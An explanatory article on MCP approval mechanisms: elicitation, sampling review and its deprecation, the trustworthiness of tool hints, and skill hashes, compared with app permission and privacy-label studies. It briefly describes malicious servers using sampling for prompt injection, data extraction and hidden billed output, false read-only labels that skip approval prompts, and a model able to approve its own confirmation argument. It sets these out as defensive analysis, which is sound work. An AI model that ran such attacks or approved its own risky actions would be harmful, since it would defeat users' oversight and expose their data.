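Anthropic made elicitation generally available in Claude on November 24, 2026, according to its announcement, *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives two examples. Supabase, which hosts databases, can ask for confirmation before it creates a paid project or runs a destructive database command. GitHub can have the user type a repository's name before an agent deletes the repository. The feature was available to subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, with Team and Enterprise customers to follow.

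According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, Anthropic presents elicitation as a safeguard for charges, deletions and permission changes. Faisal also notes that the release as a whole is meant to let agents work longer without supervision. These two aims are compatible only if server developers interrupt at the right moments, because a user who has stopped watching will see little besides those interruptions.

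Support elsewhere was uneven when the Django guide's developers checked on August 10, 2026. This table shows their findings, except for the entry for Claude's apps, which includes the November release.

| Host | Elicitation |
|---|---|
| Claude's apps | Missing in August, generally available since November 24 |
| Claude Code | Since March 2026 |
| Codex CLI | Since April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Forms and links |
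| GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio | Yes, with answers in the chat window |
| Cursor | Since August 2025, forms only |
| ChatGPT on the web (developer mode) | No documented support |
| Gemini CLI | None, returns an error |

The Agent Client Protocol, a standard separate from MCP for connecting agents to the applications people use, also adopted forms and links for asking users questions in *elicitation stabilized* (2026). It has an optional message to report that an interaction is complete, much like the one MCP removed four days later.

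Server developers still have to plan for hosts that can't ask the user questions. If only a detail is missing, such as a customer's email address, django-stateless-mcp recommends that the server let the model supply it as an ordinary argument. If a deletion needs confirmation, the server should refuse to delete. Adding a `confirmed` argument instead would make the tool work on every host, but the model could then approve its own request.

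## Human review when a server asks to use the host's model

Some tools need a language model to do their work. A mail server with a `summarize_thread` tool can fetch the messages in a thread but needs a model to condense them. Sampling lets the server ask the host to run that step on the model the user already has. Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python developers calls this borrowing the client's model. The server's developer needs no account with a model company, and the host keeps control over which model runs and what it receives. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, though it remains in the specification for now.

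### The recommended review

Suppose a user asks what their landlord wants, and the model calls `summarize_thread`. In the current revision, the server answers with the same "input required" reply that carries elicitation questions, but this time the reply contains a request for the model. The tool and the text are invented, and the format follows Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*:

```json
{
  "method": "sampling/createMessage",
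  "params": {
    "systemPrompt": "You summarize email threads.",
    "messages": [
      {
        "role": "user",
        "content": {
          "type": "text",
          "text": "Summarize these 14 messages in three sentences: ..."
        }
      }
    ],
    "includeContext": "none",
    "maxTokens": 300
  }
}
```

1. The host shows the request to the user, who can read the prompt, edit it or refuse it.
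2. If the user approves, the host sends the prompt to its model.
3. The host shows the user the model's answer, which the user can also change or hold back.
4. The client repeats the `summarize_thread` call with the approved answer attached, and the server finishes the job.

If the user refuses, the client doesn't need to send anything, because the server isn't waiting for a reply. The server's developer therefore can't tell whether the user refused or closed the app.

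Under the specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop with the ability to deny" these requests. The Model Context Protocol revision of November 2024 already had this rule. As with approval prompts for tool calls, a host can skip the review for a good reason and still conform. A host with one switch that turns sampling off for a server arguably provides the ability to deny, even if it doesn't prompt for every request. Showing the prompt, letting the user edit it and showing the answer are separate recommendations. The specification leaves the design of the dialog entirely to the host, which could display the whole prompt or just "Mail server wants to use your model".

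### What a reviewer would have to notice

The prompt above looks as if the user typed it because MCP has only two roles for these messages, "user" and "assistant", and the server's text gets the same label as the user's own words. Strangers wrote part of that text, since it includes the emails. The host has to make clear that the mail server wrote the request, and for which tool call. Linking the request to a tool call became easier when the maintainers accepted Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, which bars servers from sending sampling requests that aren't tied to a client request.

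A harmless prompt can come with sensitive context. If the server sets `includeContext` to "allServers", it requests context from every connected server, which might include the user's calendar or source code. The host may ignore this setting or trim the context without telling the server. If the host does add context, the user needs to see it as well as the prompt, because the model's answer could reveal some of it to the mail server.

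The user usually pays for these requests. VS Code, for example, runs them on "the user's configured models and subscription", according to the vendor documentation quoted in modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*. The server sets `maxTokens`, which caps the length of the answer, and the client MUST respect it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested one coding assistant and found that it displayed only a summary, so users didn't see extra text that a malicious server had the model generate at their expense.

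Finally, the user has to realize that the answer goes to the server. Little is at stake in this example because the server already has the emails. But the server also controls what goes in the tool's result, so the summary the user approved may not be the text that the host's model reads next.

A complete approval dialog would show the server's name, the tool call, the full prompt, any added context, the likely cost and the recipient. Few people would want to read all that to approve a three-sentence summary.

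### Tools inside a sampling request

Until November 2025, a server could use sampling only to get an answer from the model. *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025) proposed letting the server attach tool definitions to the request (SEP-1577). The maintainers adopted the change, which allowed servers to run their own agents on the host's model at the user's expense. Chafik intended these agents to remain under the user's supervision.

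The model first answers with a request to use one of the attached tools. The host passes that answer to the server, which runs the tool and sends a new sampling request containing the conversation so far and the tool's result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

The specification's diagram of one round of tool use shows the user approving the prompt, the tool calls, the follow-up prompt and the final answer. Each use of the model takes two approvals, so a task with *n* rounds takes 2(*n* + 1) approvals. Five rounds would take twelve, all within what the user sees as one tool call. The server also resends the whole history each time, so the reviewer has to find the new part. Both sides SHOULD limit the number of rounds, but the specification gives no figure.

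The tools in a server's request don't have to be among the ones it normally lists, so a user's allow list may not cover them, and the host may first receive their names in the request. The server runs these tools itself, where the host can't observe them, so the user's approval only lets the host send the model's message to the server.

Some of these tool calls are made only to get an answer from the model in a fixed format. In a common workaround that Chafik describes, a developer defines a single tool and forces the model to use it. A user asked to approve a call to `save_record` therefore can't tell whether the server will save anything.

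Chafik postponed the riskier idea of letting the host's model use other servers' tools while it answers a sampling request. A user who allowed a Gmail tool by mistake would then give the requesting server access to their private email.

### The case for deprecation

Less than five months after tools arrived in sampling, Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, proposed retiring the feature (SEP-2577). The proposal gives three reasons specific to sampling:

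- It is complex to build. A host needs human approval, logic for choosing a model, security measures and, since SEP-1577, support for tool loops. Van Gent believes this complexity contributed to low adoption.
- Few clients support it, although it has been in MCP since the first revision.
- Servers can call a model company's service directly, which gives their developers full control over the model and its settings.

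Van Gent also expects a security benefit, because sampling gives servers a route for prompt injection and for extracting data.

New implementations SHOULD NOT adopt sampling. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, the earliest revision that can remove it is the first one released on or after July 28, 2027, though the maintainers may decide to keep it longer. Hosts and servers that continue to use an older revision will still have it.

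Van Gent's proposal left the messages unchanged. But servers can no longer start requests, so the Python kit's old sampling function fails with an error on a connection that uses the current revision, as Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains. A developer has to rewrite that code to keep using sampling, and because the maintainers plan to drop the feature, this is one more reason to stop using it now.

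### How many hosts offered sampling

Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, had 113 entries in May 2026, and 17 of them (15%) listed sampling. The table compares sampling with elicitation and with roots, a feature the host uses to specify which folders a server should work in.

| Feature | In MCP since | Clients that list it, of 113 | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
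| Sampling | November 2024 | 17 (two only partially) | Reviews prompts and answers |
| Elicitation | June 2025 | 16 | Answers the server's questions |
| Roots | November 2024 | 9 | Usually nothing, since the host sends the folders automatically |

In an undated earlier copy of Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, 8 of 74 clients (11%) supported sampling, one of them partially. Support was therefore growing slowly when the maintainers deprecated the feature. In these counts, a small framework has the same weight as a widely used editor. VS Code is listed as supporting sampling, but ChatGPT, Claude's apps, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI aren't. When modelcontextprotocol.info checked the documentation of five hosts in October 2026, VS Code was again the only one with sampling. The site also connected Claude Code to a test server and confirmed that Claude Code doesn't declare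 the feature.

None of these tables records what review a host offers. They list a host as supporting the feature whether it shows users every prompt or none. In the May list, the entry that comes closest to describing review is for AIQL TUUI, a desktop chat app, which advertises that users can modify sampling parameters. So at most 17 clients gave users the recommended review, and the real number could be much lower.

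### Costly review or little demand

Van Gent lists human approval first among the things that make sampling hard to build. Dumbris (2026) argues in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging* that a consent mechanism wasn't worth the engineering effort for most hosts because so few servers used sampling. Server developers saw no reliable support for sampling, so they built nothing that depended on it.

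The review requirement can't be the whole explanation, because it was only a SHOULD. Developers who found it too burdensome could have shipped sampling with a simple on/off switch. But they would still have faced the risks the review was meant to address, so a careful company might have preferred to leave the feature out.

The comparison with elicitation also suggests that needing a dialog wasn't enough to stop clients from adopting sampling. Elicitation arrived seven months later and needs a dialog too, yet by May 2026 almost as many clients listed it as sampling. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support elicitation but not sampling. However, a short form is easier to design than a screen for reviewing long prompts and answers, so this doesn't show that the sampling review was easy to design.

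Roots had even less support than sampling, although the host can usually handle a roots request without asking the user anything. This suggests weak demand for features in which a server asks the host for something the server can get elsewhere. A server can receive a folder as an ordinary argument, and a company that already pays for a model can use that model instead of the host's.

Demand is hard to judge from these figures because server developers had little reason to use a feature that most popular hosts lacked. Neither Van Gent nor Dumbris counts the servers that wanted it. If many servers now call model companies directly for work that sampling could have done, the need existed and the feature's cost or poor support held it back. Another possible cause, according to Chafik, is that the rules on including context were too vague to implement fully.

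The review was probably one of several burdens that hosts had little reason to take on, rather than the reason sampling failed. A lighter review might have led a few more hosts to support sampling, but it would not have given server developers a reason to prefer the user's model over their own.

### Servers that call a model company directly

If the mail server's developer follows Van Gent's advice, `summarize_thread` sends the fourteen emails to a model company the developer chose. The user can't see, edit or refuse the prompt or the answer. The host can still ask for approval before the tool runs, but the call doesn't show that a second model is involved. The developer can truthfully label the tool `readOnlyHint: true`, because summarizing changes nothing in the mailbox. The host also can't limit the number of requests to that model or log them.

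This removes less oversight than it seems to, because a server could always call a model company directly. Human review happened only if the developer chose sampling and the host supported the feature and had built the dialog.

Some users lose privacy because of the change. The terminal app oterm supports sampling with Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer. With a mail server on the same machine, the user could have an email thread summarized without sending its text to a model company. After the change, the server sends the emails to a model company unless its developer adds support for local models.

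In return, servers can no longer use the host to add to the user's model bill or to request context from other servers. If the server's developer pays for the model, they have a reason to keep prompts short. If the server asks the user for an access key, the user again pays for the model, and the server can use the key without the host's involvement.

Van Gent is probably right that removing sampling makes hosts safer, since it removes one way for a server to put text in front of the host's model. But the main way remains, because the model still reads the results of every tool it calls, including a summary that another company's model wrote from strangers' emails.

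## Arguments about trusting what a server says of itself

A host may skip a prompt or show a warning based on a tool's hints, but the developer who wrote the tool also supplies the hints. The people who designed the annotations debated this problem before releasing them.

### The review of the original proposal

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal that became the tool annotations of March 2025, according to Dumbris. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, and especially the ones that describe how a tool operates. Since Hosmer wrote the proposal, the aim was presumably to limit annotations to servers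 that a host already has reason to believe, not to reject them altogether.

The maintainers write on the Model Context Protocol blog that they compromised by calling every field a hint, untrusted by default, and letting each host's developers decide how much weight to give it based on what they know about the server. Hosmer's stricter view is close to the schema comment against basing decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* repeats that comment for C# developers.

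A host that distrusts a hint can still weigh it against other evidence instead of ignoring it. The developer gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, thinks the specification never really answered Spahr-Summers's question. That seems fair, since the compromise settles who decides whether to trust a hint but gives them no basis for deciding.

### Why a false label is cheap

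The case against relying on a stranger's hints goes like this:

1. A host that believes `readOnlyHint: true` skips the approval prompt.
2. A developer who wants to steal or destroy data benefits when the host skips the prompt.
3. The label takes one line to write, and nothing in MCP checks it.
4. Dishonest developers will therefore use the label at least as readily as honest ones.
5. So the label gives the host no reason to think that a developer is honest.

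Economists call what a server says of itself cheap talk. As gyorgy points out, a developer types the hint and the server sends it with no signature or outside check, so nothing in the protocol distinguishes a careful developer from a liar.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that developers lose nothing by lying. Anthropic's directory of connectors and OpenAI's review of plugins both require hints, and according to Nuri, such directories reject servers whose hints don't match their tools. A developer who lies therefore risks being refused a listing. A company with paying customers also risks having to explain to them why a tool it labeled read-only deleted their files. Neither risk deters an anonymous developer whose server people install from a link.

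The Model Context Protocol maintainers now ask whether each proposed annotation is "a hint or a contract". They argue on the protocol's blog that an annotation whose value depends on its being true is really a contract and belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. `readOnlyHint` is a borderline case by that test. Its main use is to skip an approval prompt, which is sensible only if the label is true, and the maintainers consider it unusable from an untrusted server. But it can still be useful even if a few honest developers mislabel their tools.

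### Labels that ask for more caution

A dishonest developer has little to gain from setting `destructiveHint: true`, because it makes a warning more likely. A host can therefore act on that label even if it doesn't trust the developer. But a host that follows MCP's cautious defaults already treats unlabeled tools as destructive, so the label doesn't change its behavior.

A cautious label, even from an unknown server, adds protection in hosts that depart from the defaults when a server omits the label. Nuri found that VS Code offers to let the user review an open-world tool's results only if the developer has explicitly set `openWorldHint` to true. Goose, another host, has a mode in which it always asks about tools with `readOnlyHint: false` but lets the model judge tools that lack the hint.

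However, if a host honors such warnings and a developer marks every tool as destructive, users see so many warnings that they may stop reading them. A dishonest developer could also label `delete_mail` truthfully to look careful and lie only about `search_mail`, so a host shouldn't take one cautious label as evidence that the server's other labels are true.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple formula shows what a hint would have to change. A host should ask the user before a call if

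**q × d × L > c**

where *q* is the chance that the call does harm, *d* is the chance that the user catches the harm when asked, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the user catches half of all harmful calls (*d* = 0.5), a harmful call loses $1,000, and asking costs $0.10, which is what someone on $36 an hour earns in about ten seconds. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, asking saves $0.50 on average, so the host should ask, but if only one in 10,000 is harmful, asking saves $0.05 and the host should let the call through. The break-even point is one in 5,000, or *q* = 0.0002.

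The label doesn't change the size of the loss or how long a dialog takes to read. It helps only if it moves *q* across the break-even point, and that requires the label to be rarer on harmful calls than on harmless ones. Suppose that *q* is 0.001 before the host reads the label, and that half of all harmless calls go to tools labelled read-only. When an honest developer's tool does harm, suppose that it wrongly carries the label 2% of the time. Dishonest developers always use the label. The result then depends on how much of the harm comes from dishonest developers:

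| Share of harm from dishonest developers | *q* for a call labelled read-only | Average saving from asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00004 | $0.02 | Skip |
| 5% | 0.00014 | $0.07 | Skip |
| 10% | 0.00024 | $0.12 | Ask |
| All | 0.002 | $1.00 | Ask |

With these numbers, the label no longer justifies skipping the approval prompt once dishonest developers cause about 8% of the harm. If they cause all of it, a labelled call is twice as likely to be harmful as the average call, because every harmful call carries the label but only half of the harmless ones do. A host therefore needs some evidence about which developers it is dealing with before the label is useful.

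The table also overstates the benefit of the prompt, because it assumes that users catch half of the harm whoever causes it. If a dishonest developer's tool copies mail inside the server, the request looks normal and the user has almost no chance of noticing. With *d* at 0.01, asking about the calls in the last row would save only $0.02 each, and the formula favors skipping the prompt. The calls are still unsafe, since they lose $2 each on average and a prompt barely reduces that loss. The sensible choice is to block the tool or restrict what it can reach, options that the formula leaves out.

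Finally, *d* depends on how often a host asks. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that people under load approve everything if a system asks before every irreversible action. If so, an unnecessary prompt takes ten seconds and also makes the user less likely to catch harm in the next one.

### Known operators, policy engines and honest mistakes

Defenders of hints can reply that many hosts know who wrote them. The maintainers give the example of a company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login. They argue that hints from those servers can drive policy, while hints from a random server on the internet are informational at best. They also concede on the Model Context Protocol blog that most clients don't make this distinction and treat installation as the sign of trust. Nuri likewise places the real decision at the moment a user installs or enables a server. But people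 usually install a server because they want what it does, and they are unlikely to have checked its hints first.

Another reply is that a hint can be one input among several. A company might use a policy engine, a program that checks each call against rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". The maintainers think the hints needn't be perfectly trustworthy if the engine also checks other signals. This works as long as those signals don't come from the same server. A tool's name and description do, so they offer little protection against a dishonest server, although a tool called `delete_user` with a read-only label should probably be reviewed. If the engine can confirm that the server's credential permits only reading, it can skip the prompt that guards against deletion without consulting the hint. Hints are most useful when other evidence suggests that the server is honest but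 doesn't show what each tool does.

The strongest reply to the cheap-talk argument is that it assumes a developer who wants to deceive. Many harmful calls go to honest servers, and happen because the model made a mistake or followed an injected instruction.

An honest developer can also act on the labels inside the server. Nuri's Kubernetes server has an optional rule that prompts the user for approval, through elicitation, before any tool with `destructiveHint: true` runs. But if the client doesn't support elicitation, the call goes ahead unless the operator has set the fallback to "deny". An operator who turned on the rule without reading about the fallback might believe that a person approves every deletion when nobody does.

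### Evidence that could back a label

Several kinds of evidence can support a developer's claim about a tool, or make the claim matter less.

| Backing | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | The code that someone read matches the label | Whether the server runs that code |
| Signature | Who endorsed the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the endorsed claim is true |
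| Sandbox | The program can't reach files or networks outside set limits | What it does within those limits |
| Narrow credential | The account can't do more than the credential permits | What happens to the data it can read |

Code review is the only one of these that checks the annotation itself. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* (2026), a vendor's blog post, argues that a registry which checks annotations against source code could make them usable in policies. Developers can also use code review to catch their own mistakes. Nuri's project stores a copy of the server's tool list among its tests, so any change to a hint shows up in review. A reviewer can read the code that will run if the server is a program on the user's own computer, but if another company hosts the server, the user has to trust that the company is running the code it published.

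A signature proves who made a statement. Metere compares trusting a signed skill to assuming that a program is free of malware because someone signed it. (A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a procedure.) WebAuthn, a standard for logging in to websites with a fingerprint or a security key, has a similar problem. The user's device sends the site a flag indicating that it verified the user, but the site can't observe whether it did. Lundberg (2022) wrote in a discussion of the standard that the critical question for any security property is who guarantees it. A website can find that out only through attestation, a signed statement about the device's origin, and must then decide how far to trust the guarantor.

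Metere proposes recording what someone has verified about a skill and letting that decide when the host asks a person:

- **Unverified.** The host asks before every irreversible action.
- **Declared.** A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within a list of capabilities. The host asks only about irreversible actions outside the list.
- **Tested.** The skill has also passed adversarial tests. The host asks no less often than for a declared skill, but it compares the actions that took place with the log of approved ones and ends the session if they don't match.
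- **Formal.** A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within the list. Metere called this level aspirational in May 2026.

The whole reduction in prompts comes at the "declared" level, where the evidence is a reviewer's reputation. Testing adds a safeguard but does not reduce prompts further. Metere reports no measurements of how many prompts the scheme saves or how much harm it lets through, and he bases the scheme on software that his company, Enclawed, builds.

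In one part of the design, the host determines for itself whether an action is reversible, so it doesn't have to trust the skill's author. It counts a file change as reversible only if it has held the change in its own buffer and can undo it. Sending an email can't pass through such a buffer, so the host always counts it as irreversible, whatever the author claims.

Sandboxes and narrow credentials also work whether or not a tool's label is accurate. If a tool falsely labeled read-only tries to write outside its sandbox, the sandbox stops it, as gyorgy notes. But a host can sandbox only programs that run on machines it controls. Even a sandboxed local mail server needs a connection to the mail provider, and if its credential permits sending, it could email the user's messages to an attacker. A credential that permits only reading would prevent that.

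On Kubernetes, the permissions of the account in the server's configuration file set the real limit on what an agent can do. If the file covers several clusters, Nuri's server lets the agent reach all of them by default, so an operator who meant to expose only a test cluster could expose the production one too.

### Servers that change after approval

All this evidence describes a server at one moment, but developers can change a server after the user has approved it. According to the Model Context Protocol tools page, a server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one when its list of tools changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. A host that fetches the list again will detect a new tool or label even without a notice, but it won't detect that a developer has rewritten the code behind `search_mail` to copy every message if the name, description and hints stay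 the same.

Dumbris suggests that a proxy between the agent and the server could flag changed annotations as suspicious, whether a read-only tool has become destructive or the reverse. Hosts should probably treat the two changes differently. A host can accept a new "destructive" label immediately, since it may just correct an old mistake. A new "read-only" label would reduce approval prompts, so the host should keep prompting until someone has examined the change.

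Most server changes are probably not malicious. *MCP Servers Change Under You* (Dubey, 2026) describes six incidents at a web agency that runs its publishing, support and sales systems through MCP servers. They included expired sign-ins, missing tools, failed connections and wrong results. None was an attack, but Dubey warns that an agent can carry on as if nothing had happened. Dubey recommends treating a server like any other software dependency, by pinning it to a known version, testing it and monitoring it. A host that asked for new approval after every change would mostly interrupt people about routine maintenance, though it would also alert them to missing tools.

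### Approvals tied to a hash

MCP's skills extension, which lets a server supply skills along with its tools, offers a more exact way to detect changes. The maintainers finalized it on September 13, 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol working group. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists every file with its size and SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the contents. *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that an approval applies to exactly that manifest.

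In modes where Claude Code asks before loading a skill, a user can choose "Allow this version", and Claude Code asks again if the files on the server change. In auto mode, which is the default according to the documentation Cornelißen cites, a classifier decides whether to load the skill instead of the user. Users can set a rule that requires approval at every load, even in auto mode, and Cornelißen recommends one for servers run by outsiders.

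A hash protects the user only if the host compares it with one stored at an earlier approval. Yahhi (2026) reports in *Skills over MCP* that Claude Code fetches a skill's instructions, checks their hash and puts the text into the chat. The server supplies both the file and the hash, so this check alone shows only that the two match, and a dishonest developer can change both together.

Anthropic presents automatic updates as an advantage of these skills, because users have nothing separate to install. Yahhi's experience supports this. A copy installed by hand in October lacked two rules that Yahhi had added since, while updates on the server now reach everyone within five minutes. But a malicious update would reach users just as fast if they had no approval prompt. According to Arcade, which sells MCP gateways, OpenAI instead stores a copy of the skill when the developer submits a plugin,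 so later changes on the server, both bad updates and fixes, don't reach users.

Users can also approve a version without having read it. Arcade says a draft of the extension limits each skill to 512 files and 16 megabytes, far more than anyone will read in a dialog. Developers who generate a skill separately for each user can mark its files as dynamic instead of giving hashes, so the user's approval isn't tied to any fixed content.

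Hashes work well for detecting changes to skills because the host receives the whole skill. With a remote tool, the host receives only the description. It could use a hash of that description to detect a changed label, but not a change to the code, which stays on the server. An approved skill can also direct the model to a tool whose developer has changed the tool's behavior since the skill was approved.

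Companies can apply hashes to software on their own machines without waiting for MCP. Alfred and Bob (2026) describe how a small firm did this in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*. The firm hashed 60 skills, plugins and local MCP packages after reports that cloned skills were misusing developers' access tokens. In the firm's own test, the check handled all ten cases correctly. Seven involved tampering or suspicious files, including a single line added to a skill's instructions, and the firm's existing scanner missed six of those. In one of the other three, nothing had changed. The check runs once a day, so an altered skill could run for almost a day before anyone finds out. After an alert, the firm waits 14 days before it trusts the new version, unless someone overrides the delay with a written reason.

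## Studies of mobile permissions, privacy labels and browser extensions

Phone and browser makers faced this problem long before agent developers did. Their products run programs from thousands of outside developers, and the makers ask those developers to declare what each program does. Since about 2010, researchers have compared these declarations with the programs' behavior. Some declarations are requests that the platform enforces, while others are statements that nobody enforces. Developers tend to make opposite errors in the two kinds.

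### Requests and statements

The developer of an Android app lists the permissions it needs, such as reading the user's location or sending text messages, in a file called the manifest. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) worked out how Android enforces these permissions. When an app requests the location, a library inside the app passes the request to a system process, which checks whether the app holds the permission. The library may run the same check, but an app can bypass the library and contact the system process directly, so only the system process's check is reliable.

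Google included a permission system in Chrome's extension platform in 2009, along with barriers between extensions and websites. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed that design in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*. An extension's manifest lists the privileged browser functions it requires, and according to *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), even the extension's most privileged part can use only the functions listed there. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) points out that this restriction limits the damage even if an honest program turns malicious or an attacker takes it over.

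Apple introduced privacy labels in its app store in December 2020, and Google followed in July 2022 with the Data Safety section of Google Play. The developer fills in a form about which data the app collects and why, and the store displays the answers. According to *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022), Apple states that it has not verified them. A "Data Not Collected" label does not prevent an app from sending the user's contacts to an advertiser.

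An MCP tool hint is much closer to a label than to a permission, since MCP does not stop a tool marked read-only from deleting mail. But the likeness is incomplete:

| | Permission | Privacy label | Tool hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The operating system or browser, and the user | A person choosing an app | The host, often without showing it to anyone |
| If the developer leaves something out | The program can't do it | The user is likely to assume the app doesn't do it | A host that follows the defaults assumes the worst |
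| If the developer gets it wrong | The program may have more access than it needs | Usually nothing, unless someone investigates | The host may skip an approval prompt |

Apple's privacy manifest, which Apple has required since May 2024, may be the closest equivalent to a hint. It mostly contains the developer's own statements about data collection, in a format that Apple's review software can read.

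A developer who forgets to declare a permission finds out at the first test, because the feature doesn't work, but an unnecessary permission causes no error. Leaving a data type out of a privacy label causes no error either, and it makes the app look better. We would therefore expect manifests to list too many permissions and labels to list too few data types, and the studies mostly find this.

### Apps that ask for too much

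Felt, Chin and colleagues built Stowaway to measure how often Android apps request permissions they don't need. The program analyzes an app's compiled code to estimate the largest set of permissions the app could need, then compares that set with the permissions requested in the app's manifest. Android's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions, so the researchers modified Android to log every permission check, ran automated tests, and found requirements for 1,259 functions.

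About a third of the 940 apps requested at least one permission they didn't need. The researchers examined 40 apps by hand and confirmed 39 of the 42 unnecessary permissions that Stowaway had reported in them. Among the apps that requested unnecessary permissions and whose code Stowaway could fully analyze, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

Many of the unnecessary permission requests seemed to come from confusion. Developers picked permissions whose names sounded right, copied bad advice from message boards, or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which takes the picture with its own permission. But Felt, Chin and colleagues also noticed that developers had a reason to request permissions they might need later, because Android did not update an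 app automatically if the new version requested more.

Later figures are often much higher, and harder to interpret. *Beyond Google Play* (2018) reports that in two Chinese app stores, more than 95% of apps requested at least one permission they did not use. Such figures depend on a correct map of which functions need which permissions. *NatiDroid* (2021) tested two earlier maps. Both classed about 96% of apps as requesting permissions they did not need, but they wrongly flagged permissions in about 71% of the third-party apps. The older estimate of one-third is probably more reliable for its time, because the researchers checked a sample by hand.

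### Who read the permission screen

In 2011, Android showed users an app's full list of permissions before installation, and they could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and then watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without mentioning security.

In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that the screen listed them. The other ten laboratory participants knew about the list but didn't look at it during the test, and three of them said they used to look but had stopped. The researchers suggest that warning fatigue may explain this, since about 90% of apps displayed a permission warning.

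The survey also tested whether people understood permissions. It asked each person what three randomly chosen permissions allowed, and 8 of 302 people (3%) answered all three correctly. The scoring was strict, since a person had to choose every correct answer and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. Large category headings misled many people. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. The researchers themselves learned only later that any app could see and delete the user's photos without a permission.

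If approval prompts for tool calls got no more attention than this, the user's chance of catching a harmful call would be at most 17%, not the 50% assumed in the earlier example. With the other numbers unchanged, asking for approval would be worthwhile only if more than about one call in 1,700 was harmful, instead of one in 5,000. The comparison is rough, because a prompt about a particular action may well get more attention than a list shown before installation.

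Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues thought this minority might protect others by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants consulted. Hosts could similarly ask a few experts to examine a server, then show everyone else the verdict.

### Timing and context

A list shown at installation can't indicate when an app will use its permissions. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones that logged every use of a protected resource for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests. In 75% of them, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, while the user was playing Solitaire.

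Asking users about every request was impractical. Earlier research had identified 12 permissions, including those for location and text messages, as serious enough to need a dialog at the moment of use. Apps used these permissions to obtain sensitive data about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of the 12 permissions. Thirty of the 36 participants said they would have blocked at least one request, and overall the group would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed. In about half of those cases, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. However, participants didn't have to live with the effects of their choices. Blocking requests on a real phone can break apps, and Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier system that stopped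 a third of the tested apps from working properly.

iPhones already asked the user the first time an app requested certain data. Wijesekera and colleagues thought this wasn't enough, because someone who lets a map app use their location while driving may be surprised that it keeps doing so at night. They wanted software to predict which requests a user would find inappropriate. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) describes the same aim as a system that grants clearly appropriate requests, denies clearly inappropriate ones, and asks the user only about the rest.

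Later versions of Android also moved to requests at run time, which give users some context and let them refuse one permission and keep the app. Android bundles related permissions into groups to reduce the number of questions. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that most users still couldn't accurately work out which data and actions each group covers. Another study it cites found that people were more likely to refuse when the request described the personal information in detail. More detail may therefore be worth the extra reading if it makes the consequence concrete.

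### Audits of privacy labels

Checking whether a privacy label is true requires running the app and observing what it does. Xiao and colleagues did this for iPhone apps, and Arkalakis and colleagues did it for Android apps. In the newest audit, *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Software can't simulate a user on the headset, so they built a small device that connects to it as a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard, and used it to explore each app for up to 20 minutes.

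| Audit | Apps tested | How the researchers established the truth | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 | Data that left the phone while the app ran | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Nearly 5,000, in repeated rounds | "Collected": calls to functions that return personal data. "Shared": intercepted traffic | 81% overall, 69% for collected data and 44% for shared data (September 2023) |
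| Xiong and colleagues | 324 | Intercepted traffic | 58%, counting privacy policies and privacy manifests as well as labels |

None of these percentages measures the share of labels in a store that are false. Xiao and colleagues chose apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, which probably raised the rate. Xiong and colleagues counted an app as non-compliant even if only its privacy policy was wrong. On the other hand, 77 of their 324 apps sent no data during the test, and 76% of the apps that did send data had a mismatch.

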